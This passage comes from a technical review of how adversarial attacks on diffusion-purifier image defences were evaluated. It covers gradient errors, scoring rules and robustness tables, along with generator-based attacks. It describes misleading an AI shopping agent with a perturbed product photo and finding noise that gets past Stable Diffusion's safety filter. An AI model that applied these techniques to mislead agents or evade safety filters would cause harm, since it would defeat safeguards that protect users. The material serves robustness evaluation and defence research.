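Suppose, for example, that a one-pixel sampler starts from a random value and moves 5% of the way towards the input $x$ in each of 36 steps. The output contains $x$ with weight $1-0.95^{36}\approx0.84$, so the true derivative of the output with respect to $x$ is 0.84. If the attacker's code treats this guidance as a constant, it omits the output's dependence on $x$ and returns a derivative of exactly zero.

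MimicDiffusion's designers reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one classifier and 92.26% with a larger one. Kassis and colleagues say the original attack did not compute meaningful gradients because it lacked second derivatives. They repeated the evaluation with the guidance gradients included, using AutoAttack at 8/255 and 128 runs for both averaging and scoring.

| Classifier | Reported by the designers | Worst of 128 | Majority of 128 |
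|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 92.67% | 2.73% | 25.78% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 92.26% | 4.30% | 27.73% |

The fall from 92.67% to 2.73% overstates the effect of the better gradient, because the scoring rule changed at the same time. The new rule counts an image as misclassified if even one of its 128 purifications fails, which might happen to some images without an attack. The majority vote is a fairer measure. It usually gives the defence a higher score than a single purification does, as it did for DiffPure and GDMP, yet only 66 of the 256 images (25.78%) were still classified correctly under it. A single purification of the same attacked images would probably score between 2.73% and 25.78%. So at least 67 of the 90 points cannot be due to the stricter rule.

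The attack also changed, including the number of runs, and Kassis and colleagues did not test the old gradient under the new conditions. The missing gradients are still the most likely cause of most of the fall. When the attack included them, MimicDiffusion did worse under majority vote than the older purifiers it was meant to improve on.

### Signs that an attack is failing

Gradient masking is the general term for when a defence withstands an attack because its gradients mislead the attacker. Several tests can reveal it, along with many bugs in the attacker's own code.

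One way to test whether a white-box attack is working is to compare it with a black-box attack, which uses only the defence's outputs and should not beat a sound white-box attack. The usual choice is Square Attack, which changes random square patches of the image and keeps each change that raises the loss.

DiffPure passed this test. Nie and colleagues measured about 85% robust accuracy under Square Attack and 70.64% under their white-box attack, so the white-box attack was stronger, as the test requires. Later white-box attacks reduced robust accuracy to below 50% under the same single-purification rule. The test did not reveal the overestimate because Square Attack is weak against randomised defences, where a change may seem to raise the loss only because the noise was favourable. Lee and Kim's own purifier shows the same pattern, with 89.38% robust accuracy under Square Attack and 55.82%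 under PGD.

Comparing two white-box gradients is more revealing. The surrogate gradient is computed through a different sampler than the one under attack, so it should not beat a good gradient of the attacked sampler by much. In Lee and Kim's tests, it beat the adjoint gradient by more than 27 points.

Another test is to raise the perturbation budget until the attack must succeed. At 128/255, an attacker can turn every pixel mid-grey. No classifier can recognise a uniformly grey picture, so accuracy on CIFAR-10 should fall to about 10%, the rate of random guessing, or lower. If it stays above that, the attack is broken. Accuracy should also not rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows.

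If accuracy is still falling when the attack ends, the attack used too few updates and the reported accuracy is too high. If accuracy has stopped falling, the attack may have found the worst image it can, or its gradient may be too poor for further updates to help. *ADBM*'s result for 400 updates shows that accuracy under its attack had levelled off at about 46%, but this alone does not rule out a better attack.

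Lin and colleagues' November 2026 study is a good model of how to report such checks. Their agent looks at a shop page with five products and picks the one it was asked for. The attacker changes the photograph of one wrong product by up to 64/255 to make the agent choose it. The purifiers need only two to four network calls per run, so exact gradients take little compute. Lin and colleagues obtain them by recomputation, averaging over two noise draws per update for 60 updates. They report 95% intervals and call the results upper bounds on robust accuracy.

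They also tested two purifiers with longer attacks and larger budgets. One, DC-4, makes four network calls and adds more noise to parts of the page that seem important. The other is a plain purifier with a fixed noise level.

| Accuracy under attack | DC-4 | Fixed noise level |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pages, 60 updates | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| Same pages, 180 updates and a restart | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 pages, budget 8/255 | 70% | 80% |
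| 16/255 | 70% | 80% |
| 24/255 | 75% | 75% |
| 128/255 | 30% | 35% |

The longer attack hardly affected DC-4, but it lowered the fixed-level purifier's accuracy by 15 points, with an interval from 2.5 to 30. Sixty updates were therefore too few for that purifier, and its headline accuracy of 50.8% on 60 pages is probably too high. Using eight noise draws instead of two at the end of the longer attack made little difference for either purifier. Lin and colleagues also rescored the headline results with 32 new draws, which changed them by at most 2.6 points.

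The budget test is less clear. DC-4's rise from 70% to 75% means little with ten pages. Accuracy of 30% to 35% at 128/255 would be alarming for an ordinary classifier, but here the attacker controls only one of five photographs and the correct product's photograph is unaltered, so even a perfect attack might not always succeed. A control experiment could settle this by replacing the wrong product's photograph with a picture of the requested product, as far as the budget allows, and measuring how often the agent chooses the wrong product.

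The purifier that looked strongest, a version of DC-4 with more noise outside the important parts, kept 80.8% accuracy under the adaptive attack. But Lin and colleagues don't report results for it under the longer attack or on the budget test.

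## How better gradients changed the reported robustness of purifiers

At least seven groups have attacked DiffPure again since Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the same perturbation budget of 8/255, the results in the table below range from 17% to 74%. The groups computed the gradient in different ways, but they also ran attacks of different lengths and counted successes by different rules, so the gap between the highest and lowest results doesn't measure how much the adjoint method skewed them.

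### DiffPure's results side by side

WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16 are the two ordinary classifiers that testers put behind the purifier, and WRN-70-16 is the larger. The figures for DiffHammer and for Yiming Liu and colleagues' 2025 study of DiffPure's randomness come from Kassis and colleagues. "Exact" means the solver gradient. Under "any of 20", the attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels at least one of 20 purifications of the finished image.

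| Source | Classifier | Gradient | Attack | EOT runs | Scoring | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | adjoint | AutoAttack | 20 | single | 70.64% |
| Nie and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | adjoint | AutoAttack | 20 | single | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim | WRN-28-10 | adjoint | PGD, 200 updates | 20 | single | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | WRN-28-10 | surrogate | PGD, 200 updates | 20 | single | 46.84% |
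| Lee and Kim | WRN-28-10 | surrogate | AutoAttack, 100 updates | 20 | single | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | WRN-70-16 | surrogate | PGD, 200 updates | 20 | single | 51.13% |
| Kang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | adjoint, according to later papers | DiffAttack (extra loss) | several | single | 46.88% |
| *ADBM* | probably WRN-70-16 | exact | PGD, 200 updates | 20 | single | 45.83% |
| Liu and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | meant to be exact | AutoAttack | 10–20 | single | 62.11% |
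| Liu and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | meant to be exact | AutoAttack | 10–20 | any of 20 | 56.25% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | exact | AutoAttack, 20 updates | 10 | any of 20 | 30.86% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | exact | AutoAttack, 10 updates | 128 | single | 48.05% |
| DiffHammer | WRN-70-16 | faulty surrogate | its own | 10 | worst of 10 | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | exact | AutoAttack, 100 updates | 10 | worst of 10 | 17.19% |
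| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | exact | AutoAttack, 100 updates | 10 | majority of 10 | 39.45% |

The table lists WRN-70-16 as the classifier for *ADBM* because the paper compares its result with earlier ones for that classifier. The DiffAttack row needs more caution than the others. All the robust accuracies that Kang and colleagues measured for DiffPure, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, are multiples of 1/64, which suggests a test set of only 64 images. The 95% margin of error would then be about 12 points.

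### Where only the gradient changed

In the cleanest comparison, Lee and Kim simplified DiffPure to use a deterministic ten-step sampler, so that ordinary backpropagation fitted in memory, and ran the same PGD attack with both gradients. Robust accuracy was 70.47% with the adjoint gradient and 35.96% with the solver gradient, so about half of the defence's apparent robustness came from the gradient alone.

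For the standard stochastic sampler with 100 steps they had to use a surrogate, and they tried three:

| Gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adjoint, 100 steps | 74.38% |
| Surrogate, 4 steps | 62.93% |
| Surrogate, 10 steps | 50.12% |
| Surrogate, 20 steps | 46.84% |

The attack improved as the surrogate came closer to the real sampler, as expected if gradient quality matters. But even with a crude four-step surrogate, the attack using its exact gradient beat the one using the adjoint's poor gradient of the real sampler by 11 points.

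Changing the gradient method had a smaller effect on SODEF, a defence without a diffusion model, but it reversed the conclusion about whether the defence helps. SODEF passes the classifier's internal features through a neural ODE that pulls them towards stable points. Lee and Kim list 57.76% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with the adjoint method and 49.28% with direct backpropagation. The underlying classifier scores 53.69% without SODEF, so the defence appears to add about four points under the adjoint method but lowers accuracy by about four under direct backpropagation. SODEF is deterministic, so neither averaging nor the scoring rule can explain the difference.

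Replacing the surrogate with the exact gradient lowers DiffPure's reported robustness a little further. *ADBM* matches Lee and Kim's PGD settings but differentiates all 100 steps, and it reports 45.83%, which is 5.3 points below their result for the larger classifier. Kassis and colleagues compared both gradients in their own code, using AutoAttack and a majority vote of ten, and got 43.75% with the surrogate and 39.45% with the exact gradient. The difference is 11 images out of 256. They say it "unequivocally" proves the advantage of exact gradients, but whether it exceeds chance depends on how many images only the surrogate broke. Du and colleagues also found the surrogate weaker, so exact gradients probably do give a stronger attack.

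Better gradients didn't lower every figure. A much smaller budget limits the Euclidean length of the change to 0.5, equivalent to moving every pixel by 2.3/255. With this budget, Nie and colleagues reported 78.58% using the adjoint method, and Lee and Kim measured 79.45% using PGD and the surrogate. Kang and colleagues later got the figure down to 64.06%, so the surrogate attack had missed some weaknesses.

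### Where the attack changed too

The fall from 70.64% to 46.84% is the one that people usually quote against the adjoint method, but it involves a change of attack as well. The results of the two groups fill a two-by-two table for the smaller classifier:

| | AutoAttack | PGD with 200 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint gradient | 70.64% | 74.38% |
| Surrogate gradient | 63.60% | 46.84% |

With AutoAttack, the better gradient lowers robust accuracy by 7 points. With PGD it lowers it by 27.5. Switching from AutoAttack to PGD lowers it by 16.8 points if the gradient is good, and does nothing useful if it is bad. So one cannot say what share of the 23.8-point fall belongs to the gradient. More updates pay off only when they go in the right direction. (The table is slightly uneven, because Nie and colleagues ran two versions of AutoAttack and reported the lower result, while Lee and Kim ran only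 the version for randomised defences.)

Systematic error in the gradient may also explain why the original evaluation looked thorough. Nie and colleagues averaged the gradient over more EOT runs and found that robust accuracy stopped falling at five, so 20 seemed more than enough. But averaging removes only random error, so accuracy would also level off early if systematic error dominated the gradient.

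The two-by-two table also bears on a dispute over Liu and colleagues' result. They reported 62.11% accuracy with gradients that should have been exact, and Kassis and colleagues take their own 48.05% as confirmation that the earlier code was faulty. But Lee and Kim got close to 62% from AutoAttack with a surrogate gradient that worked well under PGD. AutoAttack with 20 runs or fewer could leave that much accuracy without any bug, and Kassis and colleagues averaged 128 runs. Their other test is more convincing. They repeated Liu and colleagues' stricter protocol, with ten runs per update and 20 purifications of the finished image, and measured 30.86% instead of 56.25%. The two groups' code may differ in other ways, but a 25-point gap under the same protocol suggests that the gradient was at fault.

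For WRN-28-10 with a single purification, an exact gradient gave 48.05% and the approximate surrogate had earlier given 46.84%, but these results don't show which gradient is better because the attacks and test sets differed. The surrogate attack made 200 updates with 20 runs each, or 4,000 gradients per image, while the exact attack made ten updates with 128 runs each, or 1,280. One test set had 512 images and the other had 256, and sampling error alone could easily produce a gap of 1.2 points.

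Kassis and colleagues nevertheless list the surrogate at 48.28% in their comparison and claim a slight win, though they warn against reading much into the small gap. That number appears to be the published mean plus one standard deviation (46.84 + 1.44). Their surrogate figure for the guided purifier GDMP, 24.53%, fits the same pattern (24.06 + 0.47).

DiffAttack's result is the hardest to reconcile with the others. If it used the adjoint method against DiffPure, as later papers report, it reduced robust accuracy to 46.88% with the same poor gradient that had given Nie and colleagues 70.64%. The difference would then come from the attack, mainly its extra loss on intermediate states. That is plausible, because the gradient from a state near $t^*$ goes through only a few steps of the gradient pass and so picks up less error. If this is right, the extra loss should be unnecessary with exact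 gradients. Consistent with this, when Kassis and colleagues gave DiffAttack exact gradients, DiffPure kept 39.45% under majority vote, the same as against plain AutoAttack.

### What the scoring rule did

The good attacks in the table reduce DiffPure's robustness to between 45% and 51% under a single purification. Most of the further drop to 17.19% comes from the scoring rule. Kassis and colleagues used the same classifier, gradient and attack for their worst-of-ten and majority-vote figures, but the two figures differ by 22 percentage points.

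BPDA is a weak attack on diffusion purifiers. Under a single purification, it leaves DiffPure with about 81% accuracy. In Kassis and colleagues' tests, it left 72.27% under a majority vote of ten, but only 32.81% under worst of ten. Worst of ten also counts the mistakes DiffPure makes without an attack, so even a weak attack looks strong. A worst-of-ten figure around 30% is therefore not evidence that the attack used a good gradient.

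DiffHammer's original baseline did not meet that standard. Its standard PGD attack, supposedly with full gradients, left DiffPure with 36.91% robust accuracy under worst of ten, so it was weaker than the BPDA attack. DiffHammer's improved attack lowered the figure to 22.66%. When Kassis and colleagues reimplemented that improved attack with exact gradients, the figure fell to 10.16%, and their standard attack came close at 17.19%. Under majority vote, the two attacks gave 38.28% and 39.45%, a difference of three images. DiffHammer was right about the weakness of single-purification scoring, but most of the advantage it claimed for its attack seems to have come from the faulty baseline.

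Liu and colleagues' rule is milder because they test only the finished image. Purifying that image 20 times instead of once lowered their reported robustness from 62.11% to 56.25%.

The 35.16% that Kassis and colleagues report for DiffPure with one copy isn't comparable with the single-purification results above, because it comes from an attack that stops at its first success. The paper also reports 8.59% for GDMP in this test, and it repeats both figures for the protocol with 20 final purifications. Two different tests would rarely agree exactly on both defences, so one of the two pairs may be mislabelled.

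### How much the sampler's randomness really helps

Nie and colleagues credited the 31-point gap between DiffPure's stochastic and deterministic versions to randomness. Later measurements allow a better estimate:

| Source and gradient | Stochastic | Deterministic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, adjoint | 70.64% | 39.86% | 30.8 |
| Lee and Kim, surrogate for the stochastic sampler, exact for the deterministic | 46.84% | 35.96% | 10.9 |
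| Lee and Kim, DDPM against DDIM | 44.77% | 37.15% | 7.6 |
| *ADBM*, exact, DDPM against DDIM | 45.83% | 41.21% | 4.6 |

DDPM adds noise at every step, unlike DDIM as used here. The last row is the best comparison of the four, because the attack was the same for both samplers and used exact gradients through 100 steps. Randomness helps by roughly 5 to 11 points at DiffPure's noise level. The other 20 or more points came from a weaker attack on the stochastic sampler. Even the smaller benefit from randomness depends on the settings. When Lee and Kim doubled the number of noising steps, the two samplers were about equal, at 50.43% and 51.29%.

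The figure of 39.86% is close to the exact-gradient results for deterministic samplers, although Nie and colleagues apparently used the adjoint method, with which Lee and Kim measured 70.47% on a deterministic sampler. The likely reason for the difference is the step size, which was 0.001 throughout for Nie and colleagues and 0.01 in Lee and Kim's deterministic version.

In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, the step size can determine whether the adjoint gradient has the right sign. If clean images have a standard deviation of 0.01 along a fine pattern, the deterministic sampler's contraction rate at time 0 is $\lambda = 500$, and the first Euler step of the gradient pass multiplies the gradient by $1-h\lambda$. For $h=0.001$ the factor is 0.5, and over the whole path the adjoint returns about half the solver gradient, with the right sign. For $h=0.01$ the factor is $-4$, and over ten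 steps the adjoint returns $-0.18$, while the solver gradient is about 0.04. An attacker who relies on the adjoint in this case changes such patterns in the wrong direction and gives them too much weight.

The linear example does not explain why the adjoint method failed on the stochastic sampler at $h=0.001$. At that step size, the method is noticeably wrong in the example only when the sampler passes on less than 1% of a pattern. The cause must be something the example leaves out, such as the reconstruction error along a random path or a mistake in replaying the noise. Lee and Kim suspect the numerical solver, but they compared attack results, not gradients. Nie and colleagues saw almost no change with steps ten times smaller, which is some evidence against an error that shrinks with the step size.

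### ImageNet and guided purifiers

On ImageNet the budget is 4/255, and the pattern is similar:

| Classifier | Nie and colleagues, single | Kang and colleagues, single | Kassis and colleagues, worst of 8 | Kassis and colleagues, majority of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 40.93% | 28.13% | – | – |
| WRN-50-2 | 44.39% | 31.25% | 12.11% | 29.69% |
| DeiT-S | 43.18% | 32.81% | 21.09% | 32.81% |

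A majority vote usually protects better than a single purification, yet the robustness figures measured with it are 10 to 15 points below the original ones. Stopping at the first successful vote favours the attacker, but this scoring rule is unlikely to explain the gap. Lee and Kim's surrogate lowered the ResNet-50 figure only to 38.71%. This small fall doesn't show that the adjoint method was sound, because they could run just 20 updates on ImageNet and memory limited their surrogates to about ten network calls.

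The reported robust accuracy of the guided purifier GDMP fell further than that of DiffPure. GDMP's designers first attacked only the classifier, ignoring the purifier, and reported 90.06%. Lee and Kim measured 75.59% with BPDA and 24.06% with the surrogate. Kassis and colleagues included the gradients through the guidance and measured 19.53%, again under a single purification.

A bad gradient can also mislead the designer. Lee and Kim tested GDMP on CIFAR-10 without guidance and with two kinds of it, one based on squared distance and one on structural similarity:

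| Guidance | Clean accuracy | Under BPDA | Under PGD with the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared distance | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Guidance by structural similarity adds six points of clean accuracy, but the surrogate attack shows that it loses most of the robustness. This makes sense, because guidance that preserves more of the input also preserves more of the attacker's change. BPDA detects almost none of this loss, so structural similarity would look like the obvious choice if BPDA were the only test.

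### What Kassis and colleagues' theorem proves

Kassis and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why purifiers fail. According to their Theorem 3.1, an ordinary gradient attack, averaged over random runs, optimises the entire denoising pass and in effect adjusts the score network's parameters in the attacker's favour. They conclude that the attack targets the diffusion model "rather than the classifier".

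The proof starts from the probability that a purified image is misclassified. Let $m(u)$ be the probability that the classifier assigns a wrong label to the purified image $u$, and let $Q(x)$ be the average of $m$ over all paths the sampler can take from input $x$. If everything is smooth, the gradient of $Q$ has two equivalent forms:

$$\nabla_x Q(x)=\int m(u)\,\nabla_x\, p(\text{path}\mid x)\,d\,\text{path}=\mathbb{E}_r\big[J_{P_r}(x)^{\top}\,\nabla m(P_r(x))\big].$$

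In the first form, the classifier supplies only fixed weights, and the input changes how likely each path is. In the second, $r$ stands for the random draws, and each run contributes an ordinary chain-rule gradient. EOT estimates the average of these gradients, so the proof justifies using EOT with exact gradients.

The theorem does not support everything the paper concludes from it. The score network's weights stay fixed during an attack, and the notation writes them as a function of $x$ only because the network's behaviour depends on its input. The first form also does not show that the attack does not target the classifier, because it equals the second form, which the attacker computes and which contains the classifier's gradient. Nie and colleagues tried attacking only the diffusion model, by pushing its output away from its input. Robust accuracy was 85.04%, compared with 75.91% when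 the same attack targeted the whole system. Both attacks relied on adjoint gradients, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Most importantly, the theorem doesn't imply that an attack will succeed. It includes no perturbation budget, number of updates or lower bound on the gradient. A purifier that ignored its input and always drew a random picture would satisfy the theorem. It would be useless as a defence, but its gradient would be zero and no attacker could influence its output. The theorem also doesn't cover inaccurate gradients.

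Kassis and colleagues use the theorem to argue that attacks designed for purifiers are unnecessary. Their experiments support this better than the proof does, though neither rules out a more effective attack. With exact gradients, DiffHammer was much weaker than plain AutoAttack on GDMP, leaving robust accuracy at 25.39% against 16.80% under majority vote. DiffAttack was weaker than AutoAttack on ImageNet with DeiT-S (42.21% against 32.81%) but slightly stronger on GDMP (14.45%).

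### What the defences still have

DiffPure still provides some robustness. With a majority vote over 128 copies, it kept 47.72% robust accuracy and 92.19% clean accuracy, while the undefended classifier falls to about zero under the same budget. The vote is slow, and the robust figure is an upper bound, as is any accuracy measured under attack. But the attack averaged 128 exact gradients per update for up to 100 updates, so the remaining robustness is hard to attribute to noisy gradients.

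Kassis and colleagues did reduce it to about 3% with a different attack, which makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits them by a learned measure of visual similarity. Those changes may exceed 8/255 at any pixel, so the result isn't directly comparable with the others.

DiffPure's reported lead over adversarial training has reversed. Nie and colleagues put DiffPure about five points ahead of the best classifier of the same architecture trained on attacked images without extra data. In Lee and Kim's tests, such a classifier had 66.01% accuracy under PGD, compared with 46.84% for DiffPure. Adding a purifier to a stronger adversarially trained classifier lowered its accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%. That purifier took only five denoising steps, so the full DiffPure might reduce accuracy less.

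Better attacks have also led to better purifiers. Lee and Kim designed one that repeats noising and denoising eight times, with little noise in the early rounds, and takes a vote over ten runs. Its robust accuracy was 55.82% on CIFAR-10 with the smaller classifier and 42.15% on ImageNet, where it beat the best adversarially trained model in their comparison by three points. One run takes 470 network calls, but they attacked it through surrogates that used at most 20. Surrogates with 7, 12 and 20 calls that imitated all the noise levels gave similar results, between 55.8% and 56.8%, which is mildly reassuring. An attack with the exact gradient would be a better test, and one-step recomputation now makes it possible.

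*ADBM* fine-tunes the diffusion model itself on noised attacked images, so that the model learns to remove the perturbation along with the noise. This addresses a weakness in DiffPure, which assumes that noise makes attacked and clean images nearly indistinguishable, although some of the perturbation remains at usable noise levels. *ADBM* reports a modest average gain of 4.4 points over DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at similar clean accuracy. The gain is more believable because both defences were tested with exact gradients, 200 updates and 20 runs per update.

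Better gradients cannot lower the robustness reported for a certified defence, because its proof covers every attack. Such a defence classifies many noisy copies of an image and uses the vote to prove that no change below a certain size could alter the result. However, Kassis and colleagues point out that certification needs thousands of samples per image and holds only for small Euclidean changes. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who shifts every pixel by 8/255 makes a change of Euclidean length 1.74. A certificate for length 0.5 covers such a change only up to 2.3/255 per pixel.

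A purifier whose only white-box result comes from BPDA should count as untested, because BPDA overestimates robustness by an amount that varies too much to correct for. In Lee and Kim's tests, GDMP ranked well ahead of ADP under BPDA but well behind it under stronger gradients. The robustness of DISCO, which predicts a clean colour for each pixel, fell from 47.18% to zero. It is hard to stop people relying on BPDA while they believe that purifiers are too long to differentiate through, and Wang and colleagues still listed DiffPure in 2026 as likely to run out of memory.

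Designers can make a purifier easy to test with the exact gradient by using a short sampler, because ordinary backpropagation can handle a single step. They lose little accuracy by doing so. *ADBM* reports that cutting DiffPure's DDIM sampler from 100 steps to one changes robust accuracy from 41.21% to 41.41% and lowers clean accuracy from 93.50% to 91.80%. The purifiers that Lin and colleagues attacked in November 2026 already use short samplers.

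## Attacks that optimise a generator's noise, prompt or weights

A diffusion sampler can also produce the attack. The attacker uses it to generate a new image that a classifier, face recogniser or object detector gets wrong, rather than altering an existing photograph pixel by pixel. The loss still depends on the finished image, but the attacker needs the loss's gradient with respect to the starting noise, the numbers that encode the text prompt, or the generator's weights.

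A generator's sampler runs for much longer than DiffPure's. It starts at $t=1$ from almost pure noise, while DiffPure starts at $t^*=0.1$ from a slightly noisy picture. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, the extra length does only moderate harm. If clean images have a standard deviation of 0.01 along some pattern, an error at time 0 grows 100-fold by the time a deterministic gradient pass reaches $t=1$, compared with 32-fold at $t=0.1$. But the example doesn't capture how a real picture's content takes shape early in the run, when a small change in the noise may turn one object into another.

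Here the attacker controls the sampler and can choose a deterministic one, which leaves no noise to replay. A bad gradient is also less misleading than in a test of a purifier, where it makes the defence look more robust than it is. These attacks produce a finished image that anyone can run through the classifier, so a poor gradient makes successes rarer but cannot create a false one.

### AdjointDPM's change of variables

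Pan, Liew and colleagues (2024), in *AdjointDPM*, apply the adjoint method to the probability flow equation after rewriting it. Many generators use a network $\epsilon_\theta$ that predicts the noise in an image, which is the score multiplied by $-\sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}$. With DiffPure's noising process, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\tfrac12\beta(t)\,x + \frac{\beta(t)}{2\sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x,t).$$

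The first term is linear and has a known solution, so there is no reason to let a solver approximate it. Pan and colleagues remove it by rescaling the image and replacing the clock:

$$y=\frac{x}{\sqrt{\alpha}},\qquad \rho=\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}},\qquad \frac{dy}{d\rho}=\epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\alpha}\,y,\,t\big).$$

In these variables, a noisy image is the clean image plus noise of standard deviation $\rho$. DiffPure starts at $\rho=0.34$, and a generator with the same noise schedule starts at about 152. Applying Euler's method to the new equation gives the DDIM sampler.

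Write $b$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$. Its equation loses the linear term as well:

$$\frac{db}{d\rho} = -\sqrt{\alpha}\,\Big(\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top} b .$$

The gradient pass starts at the finished image, where $\rho$ is zero or close to it, and follows this equation back to the starting noise. Dividing $b$ by $\sqrt{\alpha}$ at that point gives the gradient with respect to the noise itself.

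The Gaussian example shows what the new clock does for accuracy. A DDIM step from $\rho_k$ down to $\rho_{k-1}$ multiplies $y$ by

$$\frac{\sigma_0^2+\rho_k\,\rho_{k-1}}{\sigma_0^2+\rho_k^2},$$

which lies between 0 and 1 for any step size, so the sampler never overshoots. With the old clock, ten steps over DiffPure's range and a standard deviation of 0.01, the adjoint gradient had the wrong sign. Ten equal steps in $\rho$ over the same range give an adjoint gradient of 0.0091 and a solver gradient of 0.0082. The adjoint is 11% too large, but its sign is right. (Both are far below the continuous gradient of 0.029, because ten steps are too few for so fine a pattern.)

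Pan and colleagues tested the new variables by generating CIFAR-10 images and computing the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower distance indicates better images. With ten network calls the distance fell from 9.50 to 4.36, and with 50 calls it fell from 5.64 to 2.58. These figures measure image quality, so they are only indirect evidence that the gradients improved too.

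### Testing a classifier with generated images

The noise enters the sampler once, but the prompt and the weights affect every step, so their gradients are sums over the whole run. For a prompt embedding $c$, the list of numbers that the generator computes from the text, the sum becomes

$$\frac{dL}{dc} = -\int_0^{\rho_{\max}}\Big(\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta}{\partial c}\Big)^{\!\top} b\;d\rho ,$$

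and the weights have an integral of the same form. Pan and colleagues argue that DOODL, an earlier method built on an exactly invertible sampler, cannot supply these gradients because all steps share the prompt and the weights. But sharing is no obstacle in principle, since a program can add up each step's contribution as it goes, as ordinary backpropagation does. Their memory comparison is more convincing. For the gradient with respect to one starting noise in Stable Diffusion 1.5, AdjointDPM used 19.63 GB and DOODL 23.24 GB, mainly because DOODL's sampler carries two coupled copies of the image.

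For the classifier test, they used a generator trained on 128 × 128 ImageNet pictures and a standard ResNet-50. They generated images from ten classes and kept those that the classifier labelled correctly. For each image, they picked a wrong class and adjusted the starting noise to make the classifier predict that class, changing no entry of the noise by more than 0.8. ResNet-50 mislabelled 51.2% of 830 images after the attack. Success rates for the five classes listed in the paper range from 45.3% to 75.8% and average 59%, so the attack probably did worse on the other five.

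The 51.2% success rate is harder to interpret than one at 8/255 because the limit applies to the noise instead of the picture. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1, so a change of 0.8 is large. Pan and colleagues chose the limit to keep the new image close to the old one, but if the image's content changed and ResNet-50 classified the new content correctly, the attack would still count as a success. It would be useful to test random changes of the same size as a control and to have people label the attacked images.

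Pan and colleagues also attacked the filter that screens Stable Diffusion's output for unsafe images. They found starting noises that produced images the filter accepted, but they show only examples and give no success rate. Their other experiments, which were not attacks, optimised a prompt embedding to reproduce a visual effect such as a blurred background, and trained some of Stable Diffusion's weights to imitate the style of a single picture. An attacker could use the same gradients with a different loss. However, an optimised embedding need not correspond to any words, so it is useful only to someone who can feed it directly into the generator, which a service that accepts only typed text does not allow.

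### How much accuracy the attack needs

Blasingame and Liu built solvers for the gradient equation, called AdjointDEIS. They use $-\ln\rho$ as the time variable, but in the variables above, the first-order step is still exactly an Euler step in $\rho$. The second-order version reuses the previous vector-Jacobian product to gain accuracy without extra network calls.

Blasingame and Liu tested the first-order solver on face morphing, in which one synthetic portrait has to match two people. The attack optimised both the starting noise and an encoding of the two faces, with 20 sampler steps and 50 updates. They computed the loss with one face recogniser and scored 489 morphs on three others. A morph counts as a success only if the recogniser matches it to both people.

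| Steps in the gradient pass | AdaFace | ArcFace | ElasticFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation (their earlier method) | 92.23% | 90.18% | 93.05% |
| 5 | 69.94% | 60.74% | 64.21% |
| 10 | 94.27% | 91.21% | 92.84% |
| 15 | 94.89% | 90.59% | 94.07% |
| 20 | 99.80% | 98.77% | 99.39% |

With five steps the optimised morphs did much worse than unoptimised ones, so a bad enough gradient is worse than none. Even 10 or 15 steps brought little improvement. A tenfold larger learning rate made inaccuracy more costly still: success fell below 3% with five steps but stayed near 99% with 20. (The learning rate in the table is 0.1. The paper's text gives 0.01 for its main result, but its own appendix lists the same scores under 0.1.)

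Blasingame and Liu also measured the effect of reconstruction error on the attack. With a lower learning rate and 20 steps, recovering the states by solving backwards gave success rates of 94.27%, 89.78% and 93.87%. Storing them during sampling raised the rates to 95.50%, 92.64% and 95.91%. These gains of one to three percentage points are small but consistent. Storing 20 states takes almost no memory, and the main results use stored states.

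Once the program has stored the states, it might as well compute the exact gradient. Let $J_k$ be the Jacobian of $\epsilon_\theta$ at state $x_k$. The solver gradient of a DDIM step is

$$b_k = b_{k-1} - (\rho_k-\rho_{k-1})\,\sqrt{\alpha_k}\;J_k^{\top}\,b_{k-1},$$

and the first-order adjoint step is the same formula with $\sqrt{\alpha_{k-1}}\,J_{k-1}^{\top}$ in place of $\sqrt{\alpha_k}\,J_k^{\top}$. If both passes take the same steps, changing the index turns the approximation into one-step recomputation, at the same cost.

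For a stochastic sampler, the network term in the gradient equation doubles. Blasingame and Liu must also store the states, because they calculate each step's noise from the states before and after it. The stochastic version succeeded slightly less often, at 98.57%, 97.96% and 97.75%, which they attribute to the difficulty of taking large steps with a stochastic equation. The Gaussian example supports this explanation. With ten equal steps from $\rho=0.34$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, the last deterministic step multiplies the state by 0.08, but the last stochastic step overshoots, multiplying it by −0.84.

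### One gradient pass for many photographs

An adversarial patch is a printable picture that makes an object detector miss the person who carries it. Early patches looked like coloured noise. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) uses a diffusion model to make patches that look like ordinary pictures. Stable Diffusion represents an image in a compressed form called a latent. The method optimises a partly noised latent and computes its gradient with the adjoint method and a deterministic sampler.

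According to the supplement to *Diffusion to Confusion*, direct backpropagation would take about $4.1N + 6.2$ GB for $N$ denoising steps, so a 24 GB card could handle only four steps. The adjoint method solved the memory problem but did not improve speed, and the pass through the generator remained the bottleneck.

The speed-up came from the chain rule. A patch has to work in many photographs, so the loss is a sum over photographs that all contain the same patch $P(\ell)$, generated from a latent $\ell$. With $L_j$ the detector's loss on photograph $j$,

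$$\nabla_\ell \sum_j L_j\big(P(\ell)\big) = J_P(\ell)^{\top}\sum_j \nabla L_j\big(P(\ell)\big).$$

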